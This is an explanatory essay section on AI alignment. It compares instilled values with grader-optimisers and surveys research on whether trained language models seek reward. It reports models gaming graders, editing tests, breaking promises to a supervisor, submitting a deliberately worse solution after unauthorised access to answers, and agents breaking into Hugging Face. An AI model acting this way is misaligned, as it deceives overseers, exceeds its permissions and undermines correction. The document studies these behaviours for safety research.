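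Byrnes's own proposal for AI that learns somewhat as a brain does has the same strengths and weaknesses. Developers would find the AI's concept of "human flourishing" and make thoughts involving it very appealing to the AI. Byrnes didn't expect this AI to delude itself. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't tape a paper circle to the ceiling and train themselves to believe it was the moon, because that plan is bad by their present values. But Byrnes had little idea what the AI would eventually do. Developers might pick out the wrong concept, such as someone saying the words "human flourishing" in a video. Even the right concept is a loose set of associations that could stop going together as the AI learned more.

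In a note to *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner answered a similar objection with an example about coffee. If a parent likes lattes and their child likes mochas, the child buys a mocha without searching for differences between their tastes. Turner accepted that an AI that wanted paperclips would systematically choose plans that are bad for people, but explained this by its incentive to disempower them. That describes the AI's motives correctly, but its plans are still bad for people. The child's taste is harmless because it doesn't stop the parent from getting a latte.

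For the same reason, Turner resisted calling the problem with imperfect values Goodhart's law, a term coined for cases where something maximises a stand-in for the real goal. Shah thought that the law applied to values too, that neither values nor graders have to be perfect, and that nobody knows which design gets worse more slowly as its errors grow.

Shah and Foster discussed this using the example of an agent that already values diamonds and finds it can save energy by allowing some impurities. Across whole fleets of factories, even a 0.001% saving matters, so the agent has a reason to consider how impure a diamond can be before it stops being one. Shah said the agent's search for savings could be described as a search for errors in its concept of a diamond, which it would have to spend effort defending. Foster replied that the agent would see the danger. It might foresee that relaxing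 its standard today would lead to a universe full of things it now considers plainly not diamonds, and find a way to commit itself before making any change. Foster guessed, with low confidence, that it would accept roughly the impurities it had originally learned to accept, which would suit the developers only if they had taught it the right standard.

### What a grader can offer

Byrnes thought Turner really objected to simple graders that nobody updates, that can't tell when a plan seems sketchy, and that have to evaluate an enormous range of plans. Shah listed several things a better grader could do.

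Developers who instill a value have to choose it beforehand, for example by rewarding diamonds and not sapphires. A grader that doesn't yet know which is better can give the highest score to a plan that helps people find out. This was Shah's main answer when Foster asked why anyone with good tools wouldn't simply instill the right aim. Shah argued that people don't know what they want an AI to want, so they might prefer one that does some scientific research and nothing else, or one that helps them think about their values. Shah expected some third design to suit such work best, but if forced to choose between a grader-optimiser and an agent with instilled values, would have picked the grader-optimiser.

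Foster agreed that being able to redirect an agent after training is useful, but thought that values can involve deference too. An agent that values helping people who are hurt has to find out what would help them. It can treat what people say as evidence about their needs without making their approval its goal. Foster also noted that even if a grader gives high scores to plans that improve its own judgement, the actor will choose a plan that tricks the grader unless one of the improving plans scores higher than every trick.

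Shah thought a good grader would also see all the reasoning that led to a plan, and perhaps the AI's whole training history. If an AI proposes to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, a grader that sees only this instruction can hardly judge it, whereas the AI probably knows what the DNA is for. Shah conceded that a finished value-executing agent has the relevant knowledge automatically, since the same mind makes and judges the plan. But its developers would still have needed to understand its behaviour during training, or they might have rewarded it for putting a picture of diamonds in front of its camera.

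Shah also saw a role for the grader as the AI grows more capable. Shah thought that several people would carelessly destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains, and that a value-executing agent could make the same mistake. A good grader would reject any plan that made the AI much more intelligent without also improving the grader, and any plan to look for bugs in the grader. Rejecting a bug-hunting plan stops the agent from carrying it out, but the actor may already have looked for bugs while deciding what to propose. The grader would need access to that thinking as well.

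Turner raised the practical difficulty of putting a number on a plan, such as one to help at a soup kitchen, hold doors open and work with children. The grader might give it 20 or 0.1, and can't keep to a consistent scale because it doesn't know what numbers it would give to the actor's other plans. The actor can then choose whichever plan the grader would happen to score too generously. A fixed scale with worked examples would reduce this problem but probably wouldn't remove it.

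Shah wanted developers to oversee training with the best grader they could make. Shah didn't recommend trying to build a grader-optimiser, but thought it would be acceptable if training produced one, provided the grader was good enough.

### The picture in front of the camera

A simple count shows how much depends on training. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 real diamonds in training and its overseer rewards it each time. It also holds up pictures of diamonds 100 times. The overseer recognises 90 of the pictures and penalises the robot, but mistakes the other ten for diamonds and rewards it. The robot might learn to pursue any of three things:

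| What the robot pursues | Cases that fit the overseer's rewards, out of 10,100 |
|---|---|
| Diamonds | 10,090 |
| Anything that looks like diamonds on camera | 10,010 |
| Diamonds, or pictures that fool this overseer | 10,100 |

If the robot learns to want diamonds, the overseer's ten mistakes have done no harm, because the robot has no interest in pictures. A grader-optimiser with the same overseer would use one of the ten pictures that fooled it whenever that was easier than making a diamond. So a 90% accurate overseer could be good enough to instill a value but useless for grading a capable agent's plans. Shah had allowed for this possibility.

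If the overseer had recognised only 40 of the pictures, wanting diamonds would fit 10,040 cases and wanting anything that looks like diamonds would fit 10,060. A robot that learned the second goal would keep making pictures even if the overseer later improved, and would probably resist retraining. A grader-optimiser would stop making them as soon as the overseer could recognise them, unless it had prevented the overseer from improving. In this case the grader is safer, because developers can correct it after training.

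The third goal fits every case, however many pictures the overseer catches. It is more complicated than the others, so it may be harder to learn, but a model that already understands its overseer has most of what it needs to learn it. A robot that learned this goal would exploit the overseer much as a grader-optimiser does, even though its developers meant it to want diamonds. The later versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested had moved towards what they believed their grader wanted.

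Turner and Foster therefore need to show that training tends to produce the first goal even when a capable agent could fool the overseer, and that the agent's idea of a diamond stays close to ours when it pursues diamonds with all its ability. To show that graders are as good a choice, Shah would need evidence that developers can't instill values without an overseer who is almost impossible to fool, or that they can keep a grader ahead of its actor for as long as the actor runs. But Shah claimed only that nobody yet knows which design is better. Turner needs stronger evidence because he was asking researchers to abandon whole lines of work.

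## What trained language models turn out to pursue

Turner and Foster hoped that a robot rewarded for making diamonds would come to want diamonds. If training with a grader tends to make agents want high grades instead, developers could build grader-optimisers by accident. Language models are a good place to look for this, because companies train them heavily with reinforcement learning and researchers can read much of their reasoning.

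### Reward as a chisel

Turner set out the hopeful view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In Turner's view, reinforcement learning only strengthens whatever led to a reward, and the common assumption that it produces an agent that tries to maximise its reward confuses the agent with the training algorithm. Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) repeats Turner's example of a robot that picks up rubbish, which might learn the rule of grabbing rubbish when it appears near the middle of the camera's view. Reward produced this rule, but the rule only concerns rubbish and how to move an arm.

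Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes how an agent thinks. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about lifted paws for their own sake, but the treat gets the dog to the next stage of the lesson. Turner therefore wants developers to ask what each reward will teach the agent, rather than whether it would be a good thing to maximise. Turner also extends a common worry, arguing that if nobody knows how to make a trained agent care about people, nobody knows how to make it care about its reward either.

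Some agents could still learn to want reward. A simple robot can't, because it doesn't know it is being trained, but a language model has read a great deal about how companies train language models. It could learn the rule "work out what the grader wants and do that" like any other, and following that rule would earn reward on almost every task.

### Exploiting, reasoning and wanting

Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, supervised the study of o3's reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains that people confuse reward-seeking with reward-hacking. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. It seeks reward when it works out what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Meinke gives four cases:

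- An agent in a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles because this earned points. It hacked its reward without any concept of a grader.
- A model could cheat on a programming task by writing in the answers that the tests expect. It reasons that a grader would probably notice, so it writes a proper program. It seeks reward but does nothing unintended.
- A model in the same position concludes that cheating would earn more, and cheats. It does both.
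- A model solves the task as intended without thinking about reward, so it does neither.

Nobody could tell the honest programmer from the cautious one by reading their programs. Meinke expects the cautious programmer to misbehave as soon as it predicts that graders are absent or easy to fool.

Turner's argument also requires distinguishing between reasoning about a grader and having a high grade as one's main aim. A student who only cares about becoming a doctor may still think hard about what an examiner wants. Exploiting a grader doesn't require any aims, since a search did it in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Researchers can show that a model reasons about its grader by looking at its written reasoning or internal activity, but to show that it aims for a high grade, they have to find out what it does when the grade conflicts with its other possible aims.

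### Models that think about their graders

Højmark and colleagues asked a late version of o3, from a training run without safety training, for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. In another test, a model found a grading file in its workspace that checked for a particular piece of code. It then added that code to a program that didn't need it.

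The researchers picked these examples for their clarity, but the behaviour was common in tests designed to bring it out. Two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without any written reasoning about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from system cards, the documents companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, early training versions speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

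The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model gained unauthorised access to the right answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. The model exploited the evaluation but gave up a perfect score, so it wanted something more complicated than the highest score on that task. It may have expected a suspicious score to do it more harm later, or it may simply have wanted to avoid getting caught.

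Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished training environments that were easy to exploit from those that weren't, and that the distinction became clearer as training went on. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. So the representation was helping it earn reward, although a model could also use such knowledge to pursue some other aim.

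Outside evaluators have seen similar behaviour. The evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. It later found that when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

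Meinke gives the break-in as a concrete example of the danger. Training surely never rewarded a model for breaking into Hugging Face, so the agents seem to have worked out for themselves that it would help them score well. This is good evidence against the idea that trained models only learn narrow habits like the rubbish-grabbing rule. It is weaker evidence that a high score was the agents' main aim in general, since they were taking a test at the time.

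A model can also reason about training without wanting reward. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed this in ordinary evaluations that didn't mention training. The language model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. In the examples they found, the model seemed to think its developers shared the goals it was protecting.

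Turner's diamond story depends on this ability because the agent has to protect its desire for diamonds from further training. GLM-5.3's reasoning makes that step more believable, but Højmark and Newman point out that a model with bad goals could protect them in the same way.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what a model pursues. Models can act on beliefs they never write down, and their actions often don't follow clearly from what they do write. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a test that avoids this problem by changing what a model believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. The test is like offering someone a dull plan with a quirk that makes it sound wonderful, because both set the rating against the thing it was supposed to track.

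Researchers can try to change the belief by stating a different one in the prompt, but capable models may disbelieve the statement or suspect a test. In one such trial, a model followed the users' preference because it thought graders would reward it for doing so, though its answer alone would have made it look loyal to users.

Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote memos, news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took some false claim for granted, about 4,600 for each set of claims. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict this text, as in ordinary pretraining. The documents described what somebody wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so the trained model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

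The claims were about which programming styles were favoured by an automated grader used in OpenAI's training, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that served as a control. They covered three style choices with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks.

Teaching the model only one party's preference gave confusing results. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership supported EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might reasonably infer their preference from the grader's.

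To prevent this, the researchers gave two parties opposite preferences and trained two copies of the model. One copy learned that the grader wants double quotes and users want single quotes, and the other learned the reverse. Then

grader gap = rate of double quotes in the first copy − rate in the second.

If the first copy uses double quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative for a model that sides with users and about zero for one that ignores both parties. Before averaging, the researchers convert each rate r into log-odds, log(r/(1 − r)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

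They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each trained to please a different party. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the right party. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role less firmly than the others. The explanation is plausible, but it means the method can miss a loyalty that was deliberately trained into a model.

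### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues compared four versions of o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of parties and two directions per pair. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all the tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set those three against each other, the gaps between them changed comparatively little across versions. So the later versions hadn't just become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to everyone. The shift toward the grader was large on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but smaller and less certain on ethical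 dilemmas and longer programming exercises.

The researchers then put honesty in conflict with success. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped their preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

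| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Switching the beliefs roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise, and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70.

The late version broke its promise about as often when it believed the grader wanted the task finished as it had before reading any documents. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made another copy keep its promise nine times out of ten, against the supposed wishes of OpenAI's leadership. A developer who saw only that copy might have concluded that the model was honest.

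In one transcript, the late version restated that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that a grader that ran unit tests wouldn't pass an honest refusal, then made the promise and broke it. The researchers again chose this example for its clarity, but the overall pattern also appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

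Learning to cheat seems to make models more responsive to graders in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that rewarded any program that passed the tests, and both learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one style question, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of doing so can't easily explain the change.

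### Is the grade the goal?

These results show that a grader's supposed wishes can strongly affect what a model does. They don't show that a high grade is its main aim, partly because a model that pleases its grader to avoid modification would produce the same gap. The choice of quotation marks is also weak evidence, because a model loses nothing by using the kind its grader prefers, so even a slight wish to please the grader could determine the choice every time. The broken promises are stronger evidence because the model gave up something that might have mattered to it.

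Højmark and colleagues list several other weaknesses:

- They tested one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks.
- They compared only a few parties, so something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence o3 more than the grader does.
- Training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways, and nobody compared them broadly with the originals.
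- Models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs during a task, even if they could state them when asked.
- More capable models might notice that someone had edited their beliefs.

Differences between the documents could also make one party more persuasive than another. This could distort the size of a gap at any one point in training, but it can't explain why the gap grew, because the documents were the same for every version of o3.

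In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers had released versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, but did not find the effect. This might mean that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but it could also reflect a poor set-up. Højmark and colleagues had warned of this possibility when a new model gives a negative result, as they had to revise their own documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable measurements.

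Researchers can build a model that aims for what its grader rates highly. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one that exploits the biases of reward models and hides that it does so. It recreates a model that four teams had earlier investigated in an auditing exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues trained it to behave this way, so it is useful for testing detection methods but provides little evidence about what ordinary training produces.

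The kind of grade a model seeks also matters. Meinke sometimes prefers the terms "score-seeking" and "grader-sycophancy", because a model may want to please any overseer it imagines and not care specifically about its training reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model that wants a high score on its current task has less reason to plan for the distant future than one that wants its current motivations to survive training.

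Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to depend on context. A model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation but think about graders when a task resembles its training. This fits Turner's account of shards well, since a wish to please graders could be one influence among many, active mostly during coding tasks. Turner's diamond story already gave the agent a weak shard for reward. o3 raises the worry that more training may strengthen that shard, even when developers hope to strengthen something else.

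### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining changes like this. A trait is any feature of a model's behaviour or reasoning that can become more or less common during training. The framework measures the separate pressures that make a trait spread, so that developers can find the cause of a bad trait and deal with it directly. The paper also reports tests of the framework on real training runs.

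It predicts that if developers make training more varied while holding computation fixed, they will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier and simpler model, helps to explain why. *Physics of RL* divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Let p be the share of attempts with such reasoning, a their average reward, and b the average reward of the rest. The overall average is

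p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Training makes a model reason about reward more often for as long as doing so earns more reward, on average, than its ordinary habits do. Both averages change during training, because the model gets better at whatever it practises. If its ordinary habits soon earn as much as reasoning about reward does, training stops favouring that reasoning.

Suppose a training run consists of a million attempts, and a habit suited to one kind of task takes 10,000 attempts to learn. With ten kinds of task, the model gets 100,000 attempts at each and can learn all ten habits, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only 1,000 attempts at each, far too few to learn any of them. Skill at working out what a grader wants may carry over from one task to another. If so, the model can practise it throughout the run, and thinking about the grader keeps its advantage over task-specific habits for much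 longer when there are many kinds of task.

In simulations of the simpler model, reward-seeking became more likely as the number of environments grew, provided that reasoning about reward gave an advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills did. Even a model that very rarely reasoned about reward at the start came to do so if its training was varied enough. In one case, each tenfold drop in the initial chance of such reasoning multiplied the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor.

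The author warns against taking the model's details seriously. The model assumes, for instance, that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward. One reader objected that thinking about reward might only add work if the agent still needs all the ordinary skills. Another reader thought that drives suited to a particular situation might make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn.

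The argument also applies to more than reward-seeking. Arithmetic carries over between tasks very well, as a reader pointed out, and so does trying to do what the user asked. If a grader always rewarded exactly that, varied training would not favour reward-seeking over doing what the user asked. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where graders make mistakes that a model can learn to predict. The goal that included pictures which fooled the overseer gained its advantage in the same way in the count of the robot's 10,100 attempts. Better grading during training should therefore help, even if it remains imperfect.

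But better grading may not remove reward-seeking that a model has already learned. When the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that pursues good grades and one that pursues good behaviour act alike and earn the same reward, so training does not penalise the reward-seeking. Training on more situations helps only if, in some of them, the grader rewards behaviour the developers did not intend, and the developers notice and correct the reward.

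### Teaching values directly

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to teach the traits they want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They built realistic situations from areas such as health, science and education that called for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk or acceptance of human correction. They trained models on these situations and tested whether behaviour improved elsewhere. The models improved on several general tests of alignment.

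OpenAI's training data isn't public, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and data they made themselves. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on about 51,000 graded answers, a fairly small amount. The model improved on the trained traits in new subject areas and on general alignment tests, and it was harder to talk into playing a harmful character.

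Two other open models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their data wasn't good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. If so, the method may still work with better data. But someone who hopes to instil a value in a very capable agent needs the method to work on strong models.

These experiments give some support to Turner's hope that rewards in a limited set of situations can shape behaviour in many others, but they don't show which goal the model learned. A model might answer a new question truthfully because it aims to tell the truth, or because it aims to get good grades and has learned that graders like truthful answers. Passing more alignment tests doesn't distinguish the two, since a model that aims to get good grades would also try to pass them.

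Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence that training models not to scheme against their developers carries over to new situations significantly less well when the models are more aware of their graders. The evidence comes from earlier work by several of the same researchers. A model that is aware of its graders may learn that they punish scheming in certain settings, and continue to scheme elsewhere.

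Another approach, inoculation prompting, aims to change what a model learns from exploiting a flawed grader. If a model cheats and believes that its developers would object, each reward also teaches it to put the grader's approval above their wishes. The developers therefore tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so it still earns the reward but no longer has to defy them. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly prevents the wider harm but can still leave a model with unwanted behaviour. MONA, by contrast, tries to stop the agent from learning cheats that take several steps.

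The contrastive method could help show whether training in good traits has instilled a value. Researchers could take two copies of a model trained to be truthful. They could teach one copy that graders now reward confident guesses while users want admissions of doubt, and teach the other the reverse. A model that cares about truth should admit its doubts in both cases. If it guesses whenever it thinks graders like guesses, the training taught it to follow graders' preferences much more than to value truth.
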